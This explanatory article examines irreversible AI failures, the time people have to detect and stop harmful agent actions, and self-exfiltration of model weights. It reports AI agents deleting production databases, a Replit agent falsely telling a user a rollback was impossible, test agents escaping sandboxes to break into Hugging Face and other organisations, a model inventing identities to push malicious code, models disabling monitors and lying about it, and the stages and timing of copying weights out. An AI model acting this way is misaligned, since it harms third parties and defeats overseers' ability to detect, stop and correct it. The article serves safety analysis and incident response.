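# Irreversible AI actions and the time left to correct them

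## What makes a failure of an AI system irreversible

An irreversible failure of an AI system is one whose effects nobody can undo, even after people have found the fault and switched the system off. Such failures range from the loss of a small company's only copy of its customer records to an AI system permanently escaping human control, which remains hypothetical. Ordinary software failures are reversible because engineers notice them, repair the program and restore whatever it broke. Research on irreversible failure concerns the conditions under which this process stops working and how much time people have before it does.

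A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. An *agent* is a model with tools that let it take a series of actions on computers, such as editing files, running commands or buying things, with little human input. *Oversight systems* are the logs, monitors, tests, access controls and shutdown mechanisms that people use to see what a model does and to stop it.

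### The correction loop

To recover from a failure, someone has to detect it, trace its cause, decide what to do, stop it and restore what it damaged. This sequence is the *correction loop*, and the *correction window* is the time available for it, from the start of a harmful action to the moment after which nobody can undo the effects. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that can break at any step. For large emergencies, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists detection, verification, containment, neutralisation and recovery, which is close to the sequence computer security teams already follow.

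In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a delete command. The token gave access to everything in the account. A deletion made through Railway's website could have been undone within 48 hours, but the direct command took effect at once and also made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway recovered the database because it keeps off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. The OECD's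 *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, though Railway said slightly later that the customer got everything back.

Stopping the agent would have achieved nothing here, since it had already finished. The restoring step saved the company.

In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help twenty minutes after a single command had destroyed a business's bookings, customer data and financial records in a database with no backup. The post mentions no AI agent, but the command would have done the same damage whoever issued it. The loss was detected quickly and its cause was clear. The accepted reply explained that Railway's safeguards apply when someone deletes a whole storage volume, whereas this command had run inside a database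 and left the volume intact. Without backups, Railway had no earlier copy to restore. When the owner closed the thread, they were still trying to piece the data together from the database's log of changes.

The two cases differed in precautions that had to be in place before the failure. Vanlightly's essay on agent accidents, *Remediation*, lists the usual ones: a journal that records each operation before it runs, versioned data, logs that can be added to but not overwritten, and read-only backups. Without them, an agent's steps may be impossible to reverse, however carefully someone tries.

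### Repairing the model and repairing the world

A developer can correct a model by retraining it, rolling it back to an earlier version or switching it off. These fixes change what the system will do next, but they don't restore a deleted file, recall a product from the people who bought it or cure a patient already infected with a pathogen. Vanlightly gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person, which no change to the agent can undo once the recipient has read it.

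Repairing the damage can also leave its cause in place. Railway restored PocketOS's data without changing the model, so the next agent could still send the same command. Railway separately made direct delete commands wait 48 hours, like the ones on its website.

An agent may be unable to repair its own damage. Vanlightly recounts a case in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as though it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in the folder that had never existed, because the error that caused the loss had also corrupted its record of what needed repair. This is one anecdote, from a post that its writer later deleted, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen,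 but it is a good reason to keep the means of recovery outside the agent.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which cuts an AI system off from the data centres, networks and power it needs, from neutralisation, which removes the system altogether. If people lift containment too early, they face the same problem again. He imagines a system that has hidden pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that follows the news and restarts the system once restrictions ease. Nobody has observed a system doing this. Containment would also cause harm even if no weights were hidden. Cutting power or networks across a country would interrupt medical care and supplies of food and water, so stopping the system can add to the damage people have to recover from.

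### Four ways the loop fails

An AI system can do harm before anyone has a chance to intervene, as at PocketOS, where it took nine seconds. Gruetzemacher describes a larger version, the cascade event, in which a fault spreads across many AI systems faster than people can follow, much as in a stock market flash crash. Speed removes the chance to interrupt the harm, but the damage is permanent only if nobody can repair it afterwards.

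A failure can also be irreversible because copies of a model have spread too widely for anyone to reach them all. This can happen through *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights to a machine its developer does not control, or through theft of the weights by people. It can also happen through *autonomous replication*, the ability of an AI system to obtain computing power, install copies of itself and keep them running without help. Publishing an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, has the same effect without any malfunction. In each case, people may know exactly what went wrong and still be unable to undo it, because deleting the developer's copy leaves the others in place. A pathogen that passes from person to person raises the same problem.

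Some failures damage the tools people need to correct them. An agent that alters its logs or switches off a monitor is harder to detect, and one that resists shutdown is harder to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. PocketOS had a mild, accidental version of this problem when the delete command hid the backups from the people who needed them. A *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, can involve either dispersed copies or damaged tools. The main difficulty is reaching the agents when they run outside the developer's systems, while agents inside those systems may have access to the logs and permissions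 that staff would use to find them.

Finally, there may be no earlier state to restore. The simplest example is a deleted file with no copy, and the most serious is a death. Disclosure is another example, because once weights or dangerous instructions are public, nobody can bring back the situation in which outsiders lacked them. Such a release is therefore irreversible both because copies have spread and because the earlier state can't be restored.

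### Degrees of irreversibility

Real failures are seldom entirely reversible or entirely irreversible. When Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped a user's drive, Tom's Hardware reported that the command had bypassed the Recycle Bin and that recovery software could not restore any images. But most of the files had a backup on another drive, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, so only some were permanently lost. PocketOS recovered its data but lost 30 hours. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) covers such cases by placing compensation and difficult recovery between exact restoration and irreversible effects.

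Whether an action is irreversible also depends on who is trying to undo it. PocketOS's founder had good reason to think his data was gone, and he could not have recovered it with his own access, but Railway could. In an earlier accident, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin and then, according to Vanlightly, told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. docrocket-mad made the opposite mistake, expecting the same disaster copies to help after reading about the PocketOS rescue. A judgment that a loss is permanent or safely repairable therefore depends partly on one person's knowledge and access, and is worth checking with someone who has more of either.

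Definitions of *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, are similarly loose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described scenarios with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible", which explicitly allows for degrees. For Gruetzemacher, extremely costly cases call for response plans, while impossible ones can only be prepared for in advance. He argues that preparation can turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones, for instance by giving people a physical way to shut off power that no software can override. If he is right, people's preparations partly determine the *point of no return*, after which no available human action can restore an acceptable state.

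### The Apollo Research scale

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to grade these outcomes. It was published by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and it sorts scenarios into three degrees based on their severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both keeping the AI system from doing more and halting any process it has started.

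| Degree | Severity | Containment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below about $1.4 billion | Easy, at little or no cost | A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure until people take it offline |
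| Strict loss of control | Maximal | Impossible | Human extinction |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion; Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. To fill in the scale they reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They converted each cost into a score:

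score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0, the $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, and $550 trillion, the cost at the extreme end, scores 100. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71. Eight of the scenarios are bounded, and the other four, all extinction scenarios, are strict.

The scale is useful for keeping small accidents and catastrophes apart, but it is a poor measure of permanence. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes, on the grounds that severity and persistence roughly coincide in these scenarios. In practice that leaves one number per scenario, and the plot cannot separate an expensive event that ends within the hour from one that drags on for years. Persistence also covers less than the word suggests. In their own comparison, it is about halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall, with no attempt to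 stand the fallen ones up again. They class the Replit deletion as a deviation, and it would presumably have stayed one if Lemkin's rollback had failed and his data had gone for good. Only the strict category has permanence built into it. (Bounded loss of control is sometimes summarised as severe but of low persistence, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, put it. The original wording is "difficult, but possible, to contain".)

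Stix and colleagues also warn about the period before any harm occurs. They define a *state of vulnerability* as one in which an AI system has, or could obtain by itself, enough capability, access and permission for a single malfunction to cause bounded or strict loss of control. They think society will probably reach this state unless it restricts where such systems operate and what they may do. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't assign a probability to any scenario.

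### Active and passive loss of control

Most of the scenarios so far involve *active* loss of control, in which an AI system evades or opposes human oversight. Loss of control can also be *passive*, with no resistance from the AI system. Uuk and colleagues explain that people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing so or because they trust the results, and the decisions grow so complex or opaque that effective oversight becomes impractical. In a version that Gruetzemacher calls slow capture, human skills and the institutions that used to check the AI systems decline over years.

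Passive loss of control doesn't fit the correction loop well. The weights may never leave the developer, the logs may be complete and the off switch may work perfectly, but switching the system off becomes more disruptive as the people who could do the work by hand retire or forget how. Eventually it may be impossible to return to an earlier state, though it would be hard to say exactly when that became true. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a creeping problem for this reason, even though they left gradual human disempowerment out of their scale as too uncertain.

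The evidence is thin for both active and passive loss of control. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to active loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged the overall case "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability, and it covers systems available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. They did not assess passive loss of control. They doubt that waiting for incidents will resolve the uncertainty about the most severe cases, because people may be unable to detect such an incident, trace it to its source or recover from it.

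## How long people have to detect and stop a harmful action

People can undo a harmful action only if they get through the first four steps of the correction loop before the correction window closes. Written as an inequality between lengths of time, the condition is:

detection + attribution + decision + stopping < correction window

The time people have to stop a harmful action and the time they need to stop it are both measured from when the action begins. The time they need has four stages. Detection lasts until somebody notices that something is wrong, and attribution lasts until they know which system is responsible. Decision lasts until a person with authority over that system orders a stop, and stopping lasts until every copy or process involved has ended. Repairs can take longer, provided that whatever is needed to make them still exists.

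The steps can overlap. A company under attack can remove an intruder from its machines before identifying it, which saves time but leaves the intruder running elsewhere. One action can also have several windows for correction. A company can make a stolen password useless by replacing it before anyone uses it, but it can't take back a copied file once the download finishes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

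In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that, according to an independent investigation, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel to exchange messages and about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

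OpenAI's technical report on the incident has the fullest timeline. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a shared software service and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic caused an outage of the shared service. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline on 5 July and rebuilt it with tighter settings. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

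They entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its customers, on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of those systems to having administrator access in several places. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face counted 17,613 actions from 9 July onwards, which works out at two or three a minute.

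Hugging Face published its account on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised another alert, and at 17:37 responders began stopping ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

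OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face, and it concerned a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure. When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, it said that its security team had found the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate for the intrusion into its own systems, but Hugging Face had found and ended the attack on its systems six days before the alert.

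The dates of OpenAI's response come almost entirely from OpenAI. Redwood Research, which carried out the independent investigation with the evaluation organisation METR, looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI investigated the case.

### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins during tests that Irregular ran for them, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

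The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published its own incident report on 4 August. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* includes it among the summer's cases of unsanctioned behaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic agents. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* describes an October attack on the website of Epoch AI, which runs a mathematics benchmark, by agents that the research company Trajectory Labs was testing. Some dates in the table also come from *Profitable Panic*, a commentary that calls the alarm over these incidents overblown.

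| Action | Start | Detection | Who noticed | Disclosure | What people repaired | What they could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face; 19–20 July at OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Closed the flaws, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials | Exposure of private data and code |
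| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, by rereading transcripts | 30 July | A package registry removed the malicious package; repairs began with two victims | Code had run on 15 systems; credentials and data had leaked |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry | Unclear | Unclear |
| Agents try to enter a Canadian government website | 28 May | By 28 September | Transluce, an outside research lab | 28 September | Nothing to repair; the attempts apparently failed | No known damage |
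| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By about 10 September | OpenAI | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister | Unclear | Access to non-public files, though no personal data |
| Claude sends a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic | 9 October | A spam filter had already stopped the tip | No known damage |
| Agents misbehave in UK AISI's cyber tests | 25–28 July | By 4 August | UK AISI | 4 August | Unclear | Deceptive contact with real people |
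| Agents attack Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Same day | Epoch AI | After tests ended on 2 November | Trajectory Labs suspended its tests | No known damage |

The Medicare detection date is the latest possible one. *Profitable Panic* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government, which gives a date of 10 September, so OpenAI must have known by then. In the AISI row, the account of the deceptive contact comes from Anthropic's later review of a test at the institute that summer. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, and it was hard to get the model to abandon the attack even after Anthropic told it the developers were real.

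Victims that were watching their own systems, as Hugging Face and Epoch AI were, detected the action within hours or days. When a developer had to go back over old records, detection took from 72 days, for the Philadelphia tip, to more than three months. ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, citing Reuters, reports an even longer delay. An early version of Claude broke into outside systems in January, and Anthropic found out only in August, after an earlier review had missed it.

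These delays probably understate the problem because the table leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, which have the longest delays.

### What was still repairable

Most of these incidents did little lasting damage. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). But the agents downloaded four private code repositories and put some private data on public pages. Hugging Face could rebuild machines and replace passwords, but it could not make that material secret again.

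In the Anthropic case, the damage spread to a company that the model had never targeted. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where any computer could install it. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, which was quick given that nobody at Anthropic knew about it until July. But the package had already run on 15 systems, and removing it from the registry only prevented new installations. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems.

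The agents' aims probably mattered more than the speed of the response. OpenAI's agents were seeking test answers and did not appear to be trying to destroy data, spread copies of themselves or make their access permanent for its own sake. Detecting and stopping them took a long time, but the window for preventing most of the possible damage was longer. An attacker trying to wipe Hugging Face's storage would have had administrator access for much of a weekend. Booth (2026) similarly writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, but that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

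### Detection

People take longest to detect a harmful action on a system they don't monitor. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. These less closely monitored models also lacked some of the safeguards in customers' versions, because OpenAI had switched them off to measure the models' full abilities.

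More logging doesn't by itself ensure that people detect harmful actions in time. Anthropic had the transcripts of its break-ins for months, but only six of the 141,006 relevant test runs were part of the incidents. Once it knew what to look for, it found all three cases within a day of starting the review. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. Agents can also tamper with the evidence. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to, though OpenAI found that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors relied on.

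Outsiders found some of the activity first. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding websites where stray agents had gathered. The volunteers started from a Reuters report on an abandoned German wiki where thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had traded answers on a timed test.

OpenAI now monitors more of its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim may well be right, but OpenAI tested it on an incident it had already studied closely. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach.

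Verma (2026) argues more broadly in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. She says laboratories moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer's incidents, but the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, and people must detect a problem before they can contain it. The dates mostly support her. At Anthropic, detection took months, while stopping the tests took less than a day.

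Some evidence points the other way. TechInformed cites a survey by Kiteworks, a data security company, which found that measures for watching AI agents were 15 to 20 percentage points more common than measures for stopping them. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the subject, and its survey covers organisations that use agents, while Verma's argument starts from the laboratories that build them. An organisation can also have a monitoring dashboard and still fail to recognise an attack. So the survey doesn't really contradict Verma, but it is a reason not to assume that stopping an agent is easy once detection works.

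### Attribution

Hugging Face knew within days that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. By 16 July it had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it still thought the attacker might be using a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without restrictions. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own machines, but only OpenAI could shut them down. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut them off.

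Safeguards on commercial models also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The commercial models' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

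Attribution can remain uncertain for much longer. Transluce found that the attempts on the Canadian website resembled activity it had already linked to OpenAI's agents, but four months after the first attempt it still could not confidently connect them. In the October case, Trajectory Labs identified the agents as running on Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI has not independently confirmed this.

A developer that finds misbehaviour in its own records must then work out whom its agents affected. OpenAI has told dozens of outside organisations that its models may have bypassed their security or harmed their services, according to its later review, quoted in thezvi's *What Also Happened*. The same post relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. With so many incidents to review, a victim may wait a long time to be told, and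 until then it has no particular reason to change a password or check its systems. Anthropic notified its victims three days after finding the break-ins. In the Philadelphia case, it took nine days to tell the police about a tip that no investigator had seen.

US law did little to shorten this wait. According to Booth, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose a critical safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These laws therefore did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. On 10 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force instructed companies to report runaway agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. A company that reports to the government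 has not necessarily told the victim, who usually has to make the repairs.

### Decision

By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had detected the agents' activity and linked it to the right test, which gave the company its first chance to prevent the Hugging Face attack. If staff had stopped the test then and kept it stopped, the agents would have lost their route to Hugging Face two weeks before they used it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports these missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

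The decision looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so agents that probed a network were doing roughly what staff expected, and the activity seemed to be inside OpenAI's own research environment. Even after the compromise of 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages agents were leaving for one another. They treated the compromise as a security flaw, fixed the flaw and restarted the tests within two days, but the agents found another route.

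In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report for the nonprofit research institution RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no agreement on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or on which warning signs matter most. They also found that developers' safety policies had no consistent approach to escalation, and that there was no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, whoever is on call has to decide during the incident whether an alert is serious enough to interrupt costly work.

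They also found that detection relied mainly on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, with little checking by independent evaluators. Models may behave differently when they are being tested. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, because anyone can run and modify them with little oversight. If a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the risk, containment may fail altogether, and even a quick decision after detection would then come too late.

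Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write down their escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They proposed that governments adopt a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, track computing resources, protect whistleblowers, and consider mandatory reporting. Most of these measures save time by settling questions before an incident. The proposals are untested, since the report came out before any of the 2026 cases.

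OpenAI has since adopted a rule like this. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. If an alert reaches the response teams, staff have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses. It also depends on which alerts count as serious, and OpenAI was still drafting the severity levels when it published its plan.

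Fast decisions don't help with passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over more than they can take back. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on an earlier warning shot favors systematic monitoring over rushed intervention in a crisis, and describes the most dangerous case as one so gradual that nobody notices in time. Such a case may trigger no alert, which would leave no starting point for the 30 minutes.

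### Stopping

On 19 July, responders began stopping ExploitGym 5 hours and 34 minutes after OpenAI's alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, gained full control of a machine outside their test environment, and created an administrator account.

Shutting down the models also took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI blocked new runs of ExploitGym on 20 July and reported that all work with the family of models involved was shut down by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version that was still in light use. A large developer may have many versions of a model running for different teams, and staff have to know about each one before they can switch it off. OpenAI has said it is building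 a tool to halt tests across the company by type of task or agent.

Automatic shutdowns can also fail. In one case ynet describes, OpenAI's monitoring detected within minutes that an agent was connecting to the internet from an isolated test, but the automatic shutdown did not work and the agent carried on for more than two hours. Faster monitoring would have saved only minutes, because most of the delay came after detection.

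Trajectory Labs had similar trouble in the October tests. It asked about 40 agents to find official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. On 20 October the agents began probing Epoch AI's real website. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy and a message line. Within three hours the agents had sent the decoy 36,411 requests and written 487 messages, some in the names of real employees. Trajectory Labs learned of this from the agents' transcripts, warned Epoch the next morning and moved the test to a copy of the site. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real site. The researchers then added blocks, but the agents found ways around them.

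GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* dates the suspension of all the tests to 2 November, 13 days after the first attack. Not all of the delay was a failure to stop the agents, because from 26 October Epoch had agreed to further experiments in which they would have internet access. The researchers could have ended the runs at any point, but they wanted to go on studying the agents, so they kept trying to restrict them, which turned out to be much harder than switching them off.

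People also have to respond faster than the harm grows. According to a repost on eChai, a wiki maintainer deleted about 100 pages a day for five days while agents created about 400 a day. The backlog grew by 300 pages a day, so he could not have caught up while the agents were still posting. He then spent his evenings for five weeks cleaning up. The story is second-hand, but the arithmetic applies to anything that agents can produce faster than people can remove it.

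### A worked example with copying

The eight days between the agents' entry into Hugging Face and OpenAI's alert would matter more if an AI system had been copying itself. In a laboratory experiment by the research organisation Palisade, a chain of three such copies, each made from the one before, took 2 hours and 41 minutes. One step, or hop, therefore took just under 54 minutes on average:

161 minutes ÷ 3 hops ≈ 53.7 minutes per hop

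8 days = 11,520 minutes

11,520 ÷ 53.7 ≈ 215 hops

Eight days is enough time for about 215 hops of that length, one after another. The 5 hours and 34 minutes between OpenAI's alert and the first stops is enough for about six. If OpenAI's staff met both of its half-hour limits and then stopped the system at once, there would be enough time for one.

This calculation illustrates scale and is not a forecast. It combines a speed from one experiment with a delay from an unrelated incident, and OpenAI has not reported that its agents copied any weights. It assumes that each new machine is as easy to find and enter as the laboratory ones and has the hardware to run the model, and that no owner notices. Real networks would probably slow the chain down or break it. But the calculation also assumes that only the newest copy makes another. If every copy kept making others at the same pace, six rounds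 would produce 64 copies instead of a chain of seven.

There is also no known number of copies at which it becomes too late to correct the problem. Ten copies on machines rented from one cooperative company could be easier to remove than a single copy on a computer that nobody can trace.

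## Copying a model's weights out of the developer's control

If a model's weights exist only on its developer's machines, the developer can stop the model by shutting those machines down. The developer loses that option once there is a full copy on somebody else's machine. People can steal weights, and a model with enough access and skill could in principle copy them out itself, which is called self-exfiltration. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case involving a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, but researchers have tested most of the steps in laboratories.

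### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

Phrases such as "rogue AI" cover very different events. Sourbut warns in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that people who don't separate them may overreact to some and underreact to others. He distinguishes four kinds, two of which have already happened. Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to a computer system, by technical means or by tricking somebody. Breaking out means leaving an environment built to contain the AI. The other two, full escape and insider infiltration, remain hypothetical, though he thinks they may be close. In a full escape, the AI runs from weights on machines that its developer doesn't control, so it no longer needs the developer's computers.

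In the July attack on Hugging Face, AI agents broke out of containment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, and the agents did not copy them or try to obtain computing power of their own. As a last resort, someone could have stopped the agents by finding the right machines and cutting the power.

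Each kind of activity can happen without the others. The Claude models that broke into three organisations had not broken out of anything, because they were already connected to the internet. Mythos 5 attempted a break-in by persuasion when it pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code. A model could also escape without breaking into anything if its developer had given it access to its own weights and an open internet connection.

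Sourbut says that ordinary break-ins cost trillions of dollars a year worldwide but are largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and patching the weaknesses that attackers use. Patching helps much less after a model escapes, because it may prevent another escape but doesn't affect the copy that has already left.

### The four stages of self-exfiltration

To copy itself out of its developer's control, a model has to gain access to a complete set of its weights, transfer them to another machine, find a host with suitable hardware, and get a working copy running there.

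Models don't automatically have access to their own weights. When a customer uses a commercial model as an agent, the agent's commands typically run on one machine while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and little more than text passes between them. This limited the main experiment on the subject, Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether Claude and GPT models could install a model on a new machine, but they had to install a different model, whose weights the researchers supplied. An agent doing engineering work inside the developer's own systems might be much closer to its own weights.

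The time needed to copy a model's weights depends on file size and connection speed. An ordinary disk can hold the files until someone finds a machine that can run the model.

A suitable host needs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, but a cluster of a few can then run it. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment ran on two data-centre GPUs, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The smaller ones each needed one GPU, at $1 to $2 an hour.

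After the weights are copied, someone or something still has to install the right software and start the model. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of the 37 runs in which it did not refuse the task, but it ended up with a working model in only six.

### When the copy becomes irreversible, and for whom

An escape that fails at the last stage can still cause harm. The copying becomes irreversible for the developer once a complete set of weights arrives on a machine the developer can't access. It can't delete the files, and whoever holds them can try again to run them next week or next year.

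Other people may still be able to undo the copying. If the weights are on a rented server, the company that owns the server can wipe it, and police might seize a machine in someone's house. They need to find and reach the machine before anybody makes another copy. For society as a whole, the copying becomes irreversible once copies exist in places that nobody can list, and nothing signals when that happens. Barnett considers the similar case of weights that have reached a limited group of people instead of the whole public. He thinks authorities might manage to stop them spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had already passed them on.

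So the useful time to intervene is before or during the transfer, and the length of the transfer matters a great deal.

### How long the transfer takes

The weights of the largest open models come to about 1 terabyte (TB), according to Barnett. That is 10¹² bytes of 8 bits each, and connection speeds are measured in bits per second:

transfer time = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

Copying 1 TB at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) takes 8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours. The table gives the same calculation for slower connections and for compressed weights.

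| Outgoing speed | 1 TB, uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 1.4 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |

These are best cases for the sender, in which the whole connection is free and nothing interrupts the transfer. Developers of closed models rarely publish the size of their weights, so 1 TB is only a stand-in for the actual size.

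A developer can slow the copying of a model's weights by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. This works because the weights are far larger than the answers the model sends to its users. A cap of 10 Mbit/s would still let through about 600 pages of plain text every second, at 2,000 characters a page. A busy service would need a higher cap, which could still be low enough to make copying the weights very slow.

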